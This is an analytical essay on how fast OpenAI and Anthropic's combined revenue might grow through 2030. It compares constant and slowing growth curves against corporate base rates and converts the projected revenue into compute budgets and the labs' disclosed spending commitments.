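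Persistence seems to depend on how fast a company is growing. It is probably 0.3 to 0.5 right after a tripling, and more like 0.6 to 0.9 once growth has dropped below 100%. A constant persistence of 0.5, roughly the value in You and Bye's sketch of a maturing industry, therefore slows growth too little at first and too much later. By 2030 the two errors nearly cancel. If persistence is 0.35 in the first year after the tripling and 0.75 from then on, combined revenue ends 2030 at about $1.4 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion.

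### Nvidia, Zoom and Moderna

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, is the best example of very fast growth at great size. Its annual results show revenue of $27 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $61 billion the next year, $130 billion the year after and $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Revenue rose about 3.5-fold in the two years after it reached $61 billion. A company growing 45% a year would take more than three years to grow that much.

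Nvidia's growth therefore has almost no precedent in *The Base Rate Book*, but even Nvidia's revenue never tripled in any of those years. Its growth rate fell from 126% to 114% to 65%, so persistence was 0.91 and then 0.57. To follow the constant-growth curve, the labs would have to start at Nvidia's 2025 size and grow much faster than Nvidia ever did, four years in a row.

Growth can also end abruptly. Zoom more than quadrupled its revenue to $2.7 billion in the fiscal year to January 2021, when the covid pandemic sent people home. Its revenue grew 55% the next year and 7% the year after. Moderna's revenue rose from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021 because of its covid vaccine. It barely grew in 2022, then fell to under $7 billion in 2023 and about $3 billion in 2024.

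Zoom and Moderna are only a loose analogy for the labs, because their growth came from the pandemic and demand for AI has no such end date. But Zoom's persistence was 0.17 in the first year after its peak, and Moderna's soon turned negative. A smooth slowing-growth curve leaves out sudden drops like these, so it can be too optimistic even though it looks cautious compared with continued tripling.

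### Whether the labs belong in this reference class

One objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic had already grown faster than all these companies by 2025. According to You and Bye, technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue extremely rarely grow over 100% a year, and both labs did so easily. OpenAI then tripled its run rate again, from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later.

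Earlier internet companies grew slowly compared with the AI labs. Battelle (2025), a writer on the technology industry, compared OpenAI's forecasts with the revenue of Google, which grew more than 70% a year for five years from $1.5 billion, and Facebook, which grew from $3.7 billion to $26 billion in five years. Anthropic started from a size similar to Facebook's, with $4.6 billion of recognised revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it booked seven times that amount, a multiple that took Facebook five years to reach. If Anthropic's run rate keeps rising by $10 billion a month, it will have gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion in a year, although Burnham compared full-year revenue rather than run rate.

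OpenAI is also well ahead of the forecast that Mauboussin and Callahan found improbable. Growing 108% a year from 2024 would have brought its revenue to $16 billion in 2026, and OpenAI expected about $35 billion that year. When a company beats a forecast that had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance based on its reference class, that class is probably wrong for the company. But reaching the forecast's $145 billion in 2029 would still take growth of about 60% a year for three years, and only 0.3% of companies with over $25 billion in sales have averaged even 45% for that long.

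The choice of companies can bias the comparison in either direction. Burnham's seven companies all reached $100 billion. The sample leaves out companies such as Moderna, which passed $10 billion and then stalled, so it makes fast growth look easier than it was. But most of the cases in the larger studies date from before a new product could reach hundreds of millions of people within months. The labs may be the first companies to grow this fast at this size because it wasn't possible earlier.

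Nvidia is one of the companies in Epoch AI's comparison, according to Aigazine, but its recent growth comes from the AI boom, because its customers buy chips to train and run models like the labs' own. Supporters of constant growth therefore can't count Nvidia as an independent case of a company growing faster than the base rates suggest. A slowdown at Nvidia wouldn't be independent evidence that large companies always slow down either, since it might only mean that the labs were buying less compute.

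Believers in slowing growth can reasonably reply that every record-breaking company beat the base rates for several years before its exceptional growth ended. O'Reilly's *Forecasting Growth*, a chapter from a finance textbook, says such growth usually lasts no more than about five years. The labs have grown faster than earlier companies, but ChatGPT only turned four in November 2026, so they haven't yet shown that they can keep it up for longer.

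This reply gives much stronger grounds for expecting growth to slow than for predicting when. Zoom's boom ended at about $4 billion of revenue and Moderna's at $19 billion, while Nvidia was still growing 65% a year when it passed $200 billion. That range is consistent with a slowdown that begins in 2027 or in 2031. Supporters of constant growth can also argue that AI's market might be larger than any of these companies had.

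A sensible compromise is to use the labs' recent growth as a guide to 2027 but rely mostly on base rates for 2029 and 2030, when the two curves are furthest apart. Mauboussin and colleagues recommend giving the base rate most of the weight in forecasts of three years or longer, because growth in one three-year period barely predicts growth in the next (the correlation is 0.17).

### The labs' own plans

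In its long-range plans, OpenAI expects its growth to slow every year. In February 2026, the company was projecting revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). The Information gives the exact figure as $284 billion. Genflare's market data page, *Revenue Trajectories*, lists what it describes as company targets for the years in between, for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

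| Year | OpenAI revenue | Growth | Anthropic revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 billion | – | $18 billion | – |
| 2027 | $62 billion | 107% | $55 billion | 206% |
| 2028 | $120 billion | 94% | $95 billion | 73% |
| 2029 | $200 billion | 67% | $148 billion | 56% |
| 2030 | $284 billion | 42% | $220 billion | 49% |

Genflare is a weak source. It puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $2.5 billion, about half of what the company recognised. But its OpenAI figure for 2030 matches The Information's, and its Anthropic targets are plausible as an old plan. In those targets, Anthropic's revenue triples only in 2027 and less than doubles every year after that.

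The revenue levels in these plans are already out of date. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion by the end of September 2026, almost twice its target for the whole year. The planned growth rates are more useful because they can be applied to the labs' current revenue. OpenAI planned to multiply its revenue by 9.5 between 2026 and 2030, and Anthropic by 12.2. Applied to run rates of $50 billion and $81 billion, these multiples give a total of about $1.5 trillion, the same as the slowing-growth curve with a persistence of 0.5. The match is partly luck, but it means the curve is about as optimistic as the labs' planned growth rates, although they made those plans when they were smaller and had more room to grow.

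Such plans may be unreliable. The Information doubts that anyone can forecast revenue as far out as 2030, and reports that the investor Jim Chanos suggested OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses". Companies use these plans to raise money, so they have a reason to make the numbers high. If even those plans have growth slowing, that is some evidence that it will slow. But OpenAI's plans have also been too low. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then missed revenue goals in early 2026, which suggests that its plans can be too high as well.

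OpenAI has tended to revise its forecasts upward, raising its 2030 figure from $200 billion in autumn 2025 to $284 billion in February 2026. An unverified projection for 2027 in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) is far above the $62 billion in the earlier plan. It is three times the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI expected for 2026, so it implies no slowing in 2027. The Information reports that OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, after a period of slower growth, as customers took up its newer models and business products.

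Anthropic says more bluntly, in the prospectus it published for investors before listing its shares, that its revenue growth will slow from its historical pace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow*, 2026). The prospectus gives no growth forecast for 2027. In October 2026, the company had already told potential investors that its growth was rapid but slowing, and some of them concluded that it would have to limit the valuation it was seeking (Weinberg, *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*). An updated filing with third-quarter results then showed slower growth (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

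A warning in a prospectus is weaker evidence than it sounds, because shareholders have more reason to sue a company for promising too much than for being too cautious. Even if growth does slow, it could still be fast. Anthropic's revenue has historically grown about tenfold a year, and at a third of that pace it would still triple each year.

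## Revenue in 2030 under each curve

If the labs' combined revenue triples in 2027, the constant-growth and slowing-growth curves are identical until the end of that year. From 2028, the gap between them depends on how much of each year's growth rate carries over to the next.

### Constant growth

The formula for constant growth is:

revenue after t years = R × f^t

Suppose revenue starts from a baseline of $130 billion at the end of 2026 and triples every year. It reaches $390 billion by the end of 2027, $1.17 trillion by the end of 2028, $3.51 trillion by the end of 2029 and $10.53 trillion by the end of 2030, which is 81 times the baseline.

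The formula raises the annual growth factor f to the fourth power, so revenue in 2030 depends heavily on f. It is $2.1 trillion if f is 2, $5.1 trillion if f is 2.5, and $19.5 trillion if f is 3.5.

The result also depends on whether the forecaster projects the two labs together or separately. If Anthropic's revenue grew from its current $81 billion at the 10x a year in Epoch AI's trend line, it would reach $810 trillion at the end of 2030, more than six times the output of the world economy. Epoch AI noted that growth this fast often slows as companies scale. A forecaster who uses a combined growth factor of 3 is therefore already assuming that Anthropic's growth will slow a great deal.

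The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output at $126 trillion in 2026, up from $112 trillion in 2024. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) charts a newer IMF forecast, from October, of $128 trillion for 2026. Under the constant-growth curve, the labs' revenue in 2030 would be about 8% of that $128 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) projects that world output will rise by $26 trillion between 2026 and 2030, to about $150 trillion. The labs' revenue would rise by $10.4 trillion over the same four years, which is two-fifths of the projected increase in world output.

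### Slowing growth

If p is the persistence and g is growth in 2027, written as a fraction (so 200% is 2), growth is g × p in 2028, g × p² in 2029 and g × p³ in 2030. Revenue at the end of 2030 is then:

R × (1 + g) × (1 + gp) × (1 + gp²) × (1 + gp³)

With g = 2 and p = 0.5, growth falls from 200% to 100%, then 50%, then 25%. Revenue multiplies by 3 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 11.25 and reaches $1.46 trillion. You and Bye's sketch of a maturing industry is nearly the same and gives $1.4–1.5 trillion.

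With a higher persistence of 0.7, growth falls from 200% to 140%, 98% and then 69%, and revenue reaches $3.1 trillion in 2030. If revenue only doubles in 2027 and persistence is 0.5, it reaches about $550 billion.

| Path | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant tripling | $390 billion | $1,170 billion | $3,510 billion | $10,530 billion | 81 |
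| 200% growth in 2027, p = 0.7 | $390 billion | $936 billion | $1,853 billion | $3,125 billion | 24 |
| Constant doubling | $260 billion | $520 billion | $1,040 billion | $2,080 billion | 16 |
| 200% growth in 2027, p = 0.5 | $390 billion | $780 billion | $1,170 billion | $1,463 billion | 11 |
| 100% growth in 2027, p = 0.5 | $260 billion | $390 billion | $488 billion | $548 billion | 4.2 |

The paths stay fairly close together until the last two years, when most of the gap between them opens. Revenue passes $1 trillion a year in November 2028 under constant tripling, and nine months later under the path with 200% growth in 2027 and p = 0.5.

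Three of the paths in the table reach $390 billion at the end of 2027, so revenue at that point can't show which of them is right. Reaching $390 billion would confirm the first tripling but leave persistence unknown. The first full-year test of persistence comes at the end of 2028, when constant tripling is 50% above the path with p = 0.5.

### Slowing growth has a limit

When p is below 1, revenue never exceeds a fixed multiple of the baseline, however long the projection runs. The yearly growth rates g, gp, gp² and so on add up to g / (1 − p), which is 4 for g = 2 and p = 0.5. Since 1 + x is never more than e^x, revenue in that case can't exceed e^4, or about 55, times the baseline.

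Suppose revenue triples in 2027 and each year's growth rate is then a fraction p of the previous year's. With p = 0.5, the yearly factors of 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on multiply to 14.3, so revenue approaches $1.86 trillion but never passes it. It reaches 79% of that limit by the end of 2030. With p = 0.7, the limit is 99 times the baseline, or $12.9 trillion. If revenue only doubles in 2027 and p is 0.5, the limit is 4.8 times the baseline, or $620 billion.

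A fixed limit on revenue is implausible if taken literally, because even mature companies can grow with prices and the wider economy. The IMF expects world output in dollars to grow about 4.7% a year between 2027 and 2031. A forecaster who needs figures for the late 2030s could set a minimum growth rate of about 5% for the labs. This wouldn't change the table, where growth never drops below 12.5%.

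The limit is more useful as a check on a forecaster's beliefs. Choosing g = 2 and p = 0.5 implies that the labs' combined revenue will never reach $2 trillion a year. A forecaster who thinks AI will eventually do much of the world's paid work would need to choose a higher persistence or expect growth to speed up again later.

### Two other shapes

A logistic curve is the simplest S-curve. It starts from a ceiling K, the most that customers would ever spend in a year, and growth slows in proportion to the share of the market that the labs have already filled. If revenue would triple every year in an empty market, the formula is:

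revenue after t years = K / (1 + (K/R − 1) × 3^−t)

With a ceiling of $2 trillion, revenue reaches $345 billion at the end of 2027 and $1.7 trillion at the end of 2030. With a ceiling of $20 trillion, it reaches $385 billion and $6.9 trillion on the same dates. Making the ceiling ten times higher raises the 2027 figure by only 12%, which is less than the uncertainty in the baseline, so early revenue is almost no help in estimating the ceiling.

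The forecaster has to get the ceiling from another source, and total world wages are too high a limit to help much. The ceiling may also rise. If each new capability opens another market, a ceiling that fits coding agents will be too low for later capabilities.

Growth could also depend on the labs' revenue instead of the date. If growth is 200% at $130 billion of revenue and halves every time revenue triples, it is 100% at $390 billion and 50% at $1.17 trillion. Revenue then reaches $780 billion at the end of 2028, $1.28 trillion at the end of 2029 and $1.9 trillion at the end of 2030. Revenue has no upper limit under this curve, although the growth rate keeps falling.

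Making growth depend on a lab's revenue fits the evidence that larger companies grow more slowly. It also treats a flat year more sensibly, because a lab whose revenue doesn't change for a year can still grow as fast afterwards as it could have before. With a fixed persistence, the growth rate falls every year even if revenue hasn't changed. However, no company has ever had $1 trillion in annual sales, so there is no data for the most important part of the curve.

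### What moves the 2030 figure most

The next table starts from the path with 200% growth in 2027 and p = 0.5, which reaches $1.46 trillion, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Revenue at the end of 2030 | High figure divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2027 | 100% to 300% | $0.55 trillion to $3.13 trillion | 5.7 |
| Persistence | 0.3 to 0.7 | $0.78 trillion to $3.12 trillion | 4.0 |
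| Baseline | $130 billion to $170 billion | $1.46 trillion to $1.91 trillion | 1.3 |

Growth in 2027 has the largest effect on 2030 revenue because it sets revenue at the end of 2027 and every later growth rate is a fraction of it. This ranking depends partly on the range used for each assumption. If each assumption is instead raised separately by a tenth of its value, persistence has the largest effect, increasing 2030 revenue by 20%, compared with 18% for first-year growth and 10% for the baseline.

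Recent news supports almost any growth rate from 100% to 300% for the year about to start. Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October 2026, an increase of 14% in one month. Growing 14% a month for twelve months would multiply its revenue by almost five, while adding $10 billion a month would multiply it by 2.5.

OpenAI's recent results point to much slower growth. Its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If Anthropic triples its revenue in 2027 and OpenAI's stays flat, combined revenue grows by about 125%. With p = 0.5, combined revenue then reaches about $720 billion in 2030, half as much as if both labs had tripled their revenue in 2027.

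The baseline matters less, although people have argued about it more. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected a $70 billion run rate by the end of the year. A further $20 billion from OpenAI would raise the baseline to about $150 billion and the 2030 figure from $1.46 trillion to $1.69 trillion. Raising the forecast for 2027 revenue growth from 200% to 220% would have a slightly larger effect.

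Errors in different assumptions can also compound. With 100% growth in 2027 and a persistence of 0.3, revenue reaches $380 billion in 2030. With 300% growth and a persistence of 0.7, it reaches $8.1 trillion, most of the way to the figure under constant tripling. Growth slows in both cases, so assuming a slowdown does little by itself to narrow the range of 2030 revenue.

### The same curve started a year earlier

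At the end of 2025, the labs' combined run rate was $30 billion. A forecaster who then expected 200% growth in 2026 and a persistence of 0.5 would have projected the revenue in the middle column below.

| End of year | Started from $30 billion at the end of 2025 | Started from $130 billion at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $90 billion | $130 billion |
| 2027 | $180 billion | $390 billion |
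| 2028 | $270 billion | $780 billion |
| 2029 | $338 billion | $1,170 billion |
| 2030 | $380 billion | $1,463 billion |

The labs' revenue passed this projection within eight months. You and Bye put the labs' combined run rate at $105 billion in August 2026, already above the $90 billion projected for December. The older curve doesn't reach $130 billion until July 2027, and its 2030 figure is lower than the newer curve's 2027 figure.

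A curve started another year earlier, from $6.5 billion at the end of 2024, did even worse. With the same g and p, its limit is $93 billion, and the labs were already earning more than that by August 2026.

Starting the curve at the end of 2026 instead of the end of 2025 raises projected 2030 revenue 3.9-fold. A factor of 1.4 comes from the labs' strong year, which left revenue at the end of 2026 that much higher than the older curve projected. The remaining factor of 2.7 comes from restarting the slowdown, because the older curve had growth of 100% in 2027 and the newer one resets it to 200%.

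A forecaster who restarts the curve every December with another year of 200% growth is in effect forecasting that revenue will triple every year. One way to avoid this is to keep the original growth rates and update only the baseline, which gives 100% growth in 2027 and $550 billion in 2030. Another is to apply the persistence to actual growth. Combined revenue grew 333% in 2026, so a persistence of 0.5 gives 167% growth in 2027 and about $1.1 trillion in 2030. The second method is probably better because it uses the labs' actual growth in 2026. By that standard, assuming 200% growth in 2027 is somewhat generous.

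The constant-growth curve is much less sensitive to the starting date. If revenue tripled every year from $30 billion at the end of 2025, it would reach $7.3 trillion at the end of 2030. The strong results of 2026 raised that projection by 44%, to $10.5 trillion.

### From run rate to a year's revenue

All the figures so far are run rates at the end of a year, which are higher than the revenue the labs will recognise over the whole year. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of f during the year, the revenue they recognise is this fraction of the year-end run rate:

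(f − 1) / (f × ln f)

A year's revenue is 61% of the run rate on its last day if revenue triples during the year, 72% if it doubles, 82% if it grows 50% and 90% if it grows 25%. If the run rate is based on all of December's sales instead, the figure for a tripling is 63%. Because the percentage is lower when growth is faster, comparing run rates exaggerates the gap in 2030 revenue between the two curves.

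| Year | Recognised revenue, constant tripling | Recognised revenue, 200% growth in 2027 and p = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $237 billion | $237 billion | 1.0 |
| 2028 | $710 billion | $563 billion | 1.3 |
| 2029 | $2,130 billion | $962 billion | 2.2 |
| 2030 | $6,390 billion | $1,311 billion | 4.9 |

In 2030, constant tripling gives 7.2 times the run rate that slowing growth does, but 4.9 times the recognised revenue. Over the four years, the labs would take in $9.5 trillion under constant tripling and $3.1 trillion under slowing growth, a ratio of about 3. Labs have to pay each year's bills with the money that comes in that year, so recognised revenue is a better starting point than run rate for estimating what they can spend.

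The formula is only approximate because revenue doesn't grow at a constant percentage rate within a year. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to You and Bye. Constant percentage growth between those figures would have produced $3.6 billion of revenue, but Anthropic recognised $4.6 billion. That is closer to the $5 billion it would have earned if its run rate had risen by the same dollar amount every month.

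The estimate is better for OpenAI in 2026. Ghaffary reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said annualised revenue topped $20 billion in 2025. If it grew at a constant rate from $20 billion to $50 billion over 2026, OpenAI would recognise about $33 billion for the year. OpenAI expected about $35 billion. The formula was too low both times, as happens when growth is faster early in the year than late.

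The labs' plans for 2030 also cover the whole year, so they are comparable with recognised revenue. OpenAI's and Anthropic's older plans add up to about $500 billion. Even the lowest path in the first table, with 100% growth in 2027 and p = 0.5, gives slightly more, at $517 billion of recognised revenue in 2030.

### Averaging the curves

Averaging the two curves gives 2030 revenue of $6.0 trillion, the mean of $10.53 trillion under constant tripling and $1.46 trillion under slowing growth. Constant tripling accounts for 88% of that mean, even though both curves have equal weight. Replacing the slowing-growth figure with zero would only lower the mean to $5.3 trillion.

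Mean revenue stays high even when constant tripling is given a low weight. At a weight of 20%, the mean is $3.3 trillion, more than twice the revenue under slowing growth, which the forecaster considers four times as likely. Constant tripling accounts for over half of the mean whenever its weight is above 12%.

Growth in the averaged curve also slows and then speeds up again, even though it holds steady in one of the original curves and slows in the other. The averaged curve's growth factor is 3 in 2027, 2.5 in 2028, 2.4 in 2029 and 2.6 in 2030. It keeps rising towards 3 after that because the constant-tripling curve makes up a growing share of the total.

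Other ways of averaging give lower results. Averaging the two growth factors for each year gives 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, which produce revenue of $4.7 trillion. The geometric mean, the square root of the two revenues multiplied together, is $3.9 trillion. It treats being three times too high as the same size of error as being three times too low, which suits a quantity that grows by multiplication. But the two projections are very different, and revenue might well end up near one of them and far from the geometric mean.

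The ordinary mean is the right number for some purposes, such as valuing an investor's fixed share of the labs' revenue, because even a small chance of $10 trillion is worth a lot. But it is a poor guide to what will probably happen. Someone who is 80% confident that growth will slow should expect revenue of around $1.5 trillion in 2030 and state the 20% chance of $10.5 trillion separately.

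## The compute budgets each curve implies

In 2030, OpenAI and Anthropic would take in about $6.4 trillion if their revenue triples every year, or $1.3 trillion if it triples in 2027 and percentage growth then halves each year. Converting those sums into compute takes two steps:

compute budget = recognised revenue × share spent on compute + outside capital

capacity in gigawatts = compute budget / yearly cost of one gigawatt

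The first step uses recognised revenue for the calendar year, because the December run rate would overstate the budget by more than half in a year when revenue triples. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The industry measures data centres by the power they draw because chips change every year or two, while a site's power supply stays much the same.

### The share of revenue that goes on compute

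Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or 57% of its revenue, according to Sacra. In the same months of 2025, it spent $4.4 billion, or 172% of its revenue, with investors paying the difference. The 2025 percentage is based on revenue of about $2.5 billion, calculated from the 1,206% growth rate in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

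The share was about 72% in the first quarter of 2026, 48% in the second and 58% in the third. The third-quarter rise came largely from $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, half of the quarter's compute bill. This compute cost "significantly more" than compute on multi-year contracts, according to the company's filing, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If multi-year contracts had supplied that capacity for a third less (a hypothetical discount), the share would have stayed at 48%.

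Anthropic can't raise the share of revenue it spends on compute much further without outside money. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and donations, was 15% in the third quarter. It could have spent another 15% of revenue on compute, or 73% in total, before it started losing money on that measure.

OpenAI has spent more than this. Dean cites a New York Times report that OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on computing in 2024, about 135% of that year's revenue. Dean thought the share would fall as the leading lab grew, from 150% in 2024 to 89% in 2026 and 71% in 2027. Anthropic's share fell faster than that.

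A share of 60% is a reasonable assumption for 2030, since it is close to Anthropic's recent figures and leaves room for other costs. The share could be lower if Anthropic replaces its short-term contracts with cheaper long-term ones. Price cuts would raise it, because the same compute would bring in less revenue. Anthropic's price cuts and contract discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan.

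The compute budget pays for both training new models and running existing ones for customers. Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training as on serving customers in 2026, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the company's data centres (Parekh, 2026). Most of the budget is for training for now, but a forecaster interested in AI progress can't treat all of it as training compute.

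### What a gigawatt costs for a year

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion to build per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The building lasts for decades and the chips for several years, so the yearly cost includes a share of each part's upfront cost, spread over its life, plus interest and running costs.

The yearly cost per gigawatt depends mostly on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI puts it at about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. This section uses the midpoint, $10 billion.

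Rental prices are close to that. Parekh describes a campus in Louisiana that will draw 330 megawatts and deliver 245 megawatts of usable compute to Anthropic. At disclosed long-term rates, leasing the chips might cost about $200 million a month, or $9.8 billion a year per usable gigawatt. Total power is about a third higher than usable compute, so a forecaster who counts total power would get a lower cost per gigawatt and more gigawatts from the same budget.

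Anthropic's spending is also consistent with a cost of $10 billion per gigawatt a year. Its third-quarter bill comes to $39 billion a year, which would pay for 3.9 gigawatts at that rate. Parekh cites an estimate from Measured AI, a newsletter on data centre construction, that Anthropic's capacity is growing from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 gigawatts in 2026.

### Budgets from revenue alone

The table applies a 60% share and a cost of $10 billion per gigawatt-year to three revenue paths, with no outside capital. In both slowing paths, growth halves each year after 2027. One starts with 200% growth in 2027 and the other with 100%.

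| Year | Tripling every year | Slowing from 200% | Slowing from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $142 billion (14 GW) | $142 billion (14 GW) | $113 billion (11 GW) |
| 2028 | $426 billion (43 GW) | $338 billion (34 GW) | $192 billion (19 GW) |
| 2029 | $1,278 billion (128 GW) | $577 billion (58 GW) | $262 billion (26 GW) |
| 2030 | $3,834 billion (383 GW) | $786 billion (79 GW) | $310 billion (31 GW) |
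| Total | $5,680 billion | $1,843 billion | $877 billion |

The cost per gigawatt is uncertain, but it changes the result for every path by the same proportion. At $7 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, the 2030 budget pays for 295–548 gigawatts if revenue triples every year, 60–112 if growth slows from 200%, and 24–44 if it slows from 100%. These ranges don't overlap, so the revenue path matters more than even a large error in the cost.

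Building 383 gigawatts at Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt would cost about $17 trillion. *Dylan Patel*, the introduction to an interview with the chip analyst of that name, forecasts that the whole AI industry will make over $10 trillion of capital investments by the end of the decade. That capacity would also equal more than a quarter of the total US generating capacity that Dean projected for 2027. Even if customers were willing to pay for that much AI, suppliers might not be able to build the data centres in time.

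A dollar will also buy much more computing in 2030 than in 2026. Dean expects AI chips' performance per dollar to improve about 1.4-fold a year, or 3.8-fold over four years. The $310 billion budget on the lowest path would then buy as much computing as $1.2 trillion does in 2026. So the labs' computing power can keep growing quickly even if their revenue growth slows sharply.

### When outside capital narrows the gap

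If the labs pay for all their compute from revenue and spend the same share of it on every path, their compute budgets are proportional to revenue. Both are 4.9 times as high in 2030 with constant tripling as with growth slowing from 200%. The same is true if investors supply money in proportion to revenue.

Outside capital narrows the gap only if labs can raise nearly as much on the slower-growth path as on the faster one. If they raised $500 billion in 2030 on either path, the ratio would fall from 4.9 to 3.4. Cutting it in half would take $1.3 trillion in that one year, about fifteen times what SpaceX raised in its June 2026 listing. That listing raised $86 billion, a record at the time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

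In the next two years, though, outside capital can cover most of the difference. The gap between those two budgets is $88 billion in 2028. Anthropic alone had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September 2026, before its share listing. At the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares the company itself is selling would raise another $56–63 billion before fees. A lab with that much funding can keep buying compute through a year of disappointing sales.

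Much of the outside money in AI pays for construction and doesn't add to a lab's yearly budget. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies borrow to build the data centres, relying on Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Anthropic avoids the construction cost of $44 billion per gigawatt but must pay the rent out of its compute budget. It must also repay any financing from suppliers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

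Construction finance matters most when growth is fast. If revenue keeps tripling every year, capacity rises by about 255 gigawatts between 2029 and 2030, which would cost around $11 trillion to build. If growth slows from 200%, capacity rises by 21 gigawatts, at a cost of about $0.9 trillion. Lenders and landlords have to provide the money before the labs earn the revenue to pay rent, so they would need to expect the tripling at least a year ahead.

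OpenAI's trouble raising money while its sales are flat suggests that investors could also widen the gap. If investors added money equal to 20% of revenue when revenue kept tripling and nothing when growth slowed (both figures are invented), the ratio between the 2030 budgets would rise from 4.9 to 6.5. Outside capital will probably soften a slowdown in 2027 or 2028 but widen the gap by 2030, when the labs will have spent their current cash and will need new investors.

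### What the labs have committed to spend

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for compute, in a filing on 2 November 2026. According to MarketWatch, $447.5 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by September 2027, and the rest runs to 2045. An amended filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due before the end of 2030 to $451.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of the total therefore falls due in the period that the revenue curves cover.

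A large part of this is hard to escape. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the minimum payments to the three biggest cloud providers:

| Provider | Minimum | Period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
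| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity it hasn't delivered |

These minimums come to 31% of the $895.4 billion. Anthropic owes them even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the providers deliver it. According to Forlini, the other agreements include up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029 and $125.2 billion of rent, before interest, on five-year leases for Anthropic's own data centres.

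Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract but not yet delivered. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with minimum spending, which would make its income a little more fixed, like its compute bills.

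OpenAI's figure is a plan, so it is easier to change. In February 2026, Ghaffary reported that the company was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion by 2030. It had previously cited commitments of more than $1.4 trillion but said only that it would spend the money "in the coming years", so part of the reduction may come from counting a shorter period.

The next table shows how fast each lab's revenue must grow for 60% of it to cover these sums. It starts from run rates of $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2026, and treats OpenAI's $600 billion as the total for 2026 to 2030.

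| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending through 2030 | $452 billion | $600 billion |
| Revenue needed | $753 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Steady yearly growth needed | 44% | 92% |
| 60% of revenue, slowing from 100% | $559 billion | $358 billion |
| 60% of revenue, slowing from 200% | $1,161 billion | $730 billion |
| 60% of revenue, tripling every year | $3,551 billion | $2,206 billion |

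On the lowest of the three paths, Anthropic could pay for everything it has signed and have about $100 billion left over. That path, with growth slowing from 100%, would give it $200 billion of revenue in 2028, close to the $190–200 billion that Parekh reports the company projects. So although its commitments are very large, they are cautious compared with its recent growth.

Anthropic's tightest period is the first year, the twelve months after September 2026, when it owes $70.7 billion. That would take 87% of its revenue if sales stayed at October's pace. Revenue would have to total $118 billion over those months, 46% above October's pace, to bring the share down to 60%. Anthropic's cash could cover the bill if necessary.

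OpenAI needs much faster growth, with revenue almost doubling every year for four years, but its sales have just been flat for two months. If its growth starts at 100% a year and then slows, 60% of its revenue would fall about $240 billion short of its $600 billion plan. Investors would have to fill the gap, or OpenAI would have to cut the plan again. Its earlier revenue targets for 2026 to 2030, listed by Genflare, add up to about $700 billion. Spending $600 billion would take 86% of that, so OpenAI was probably counting on investors' money even if it met its targets.

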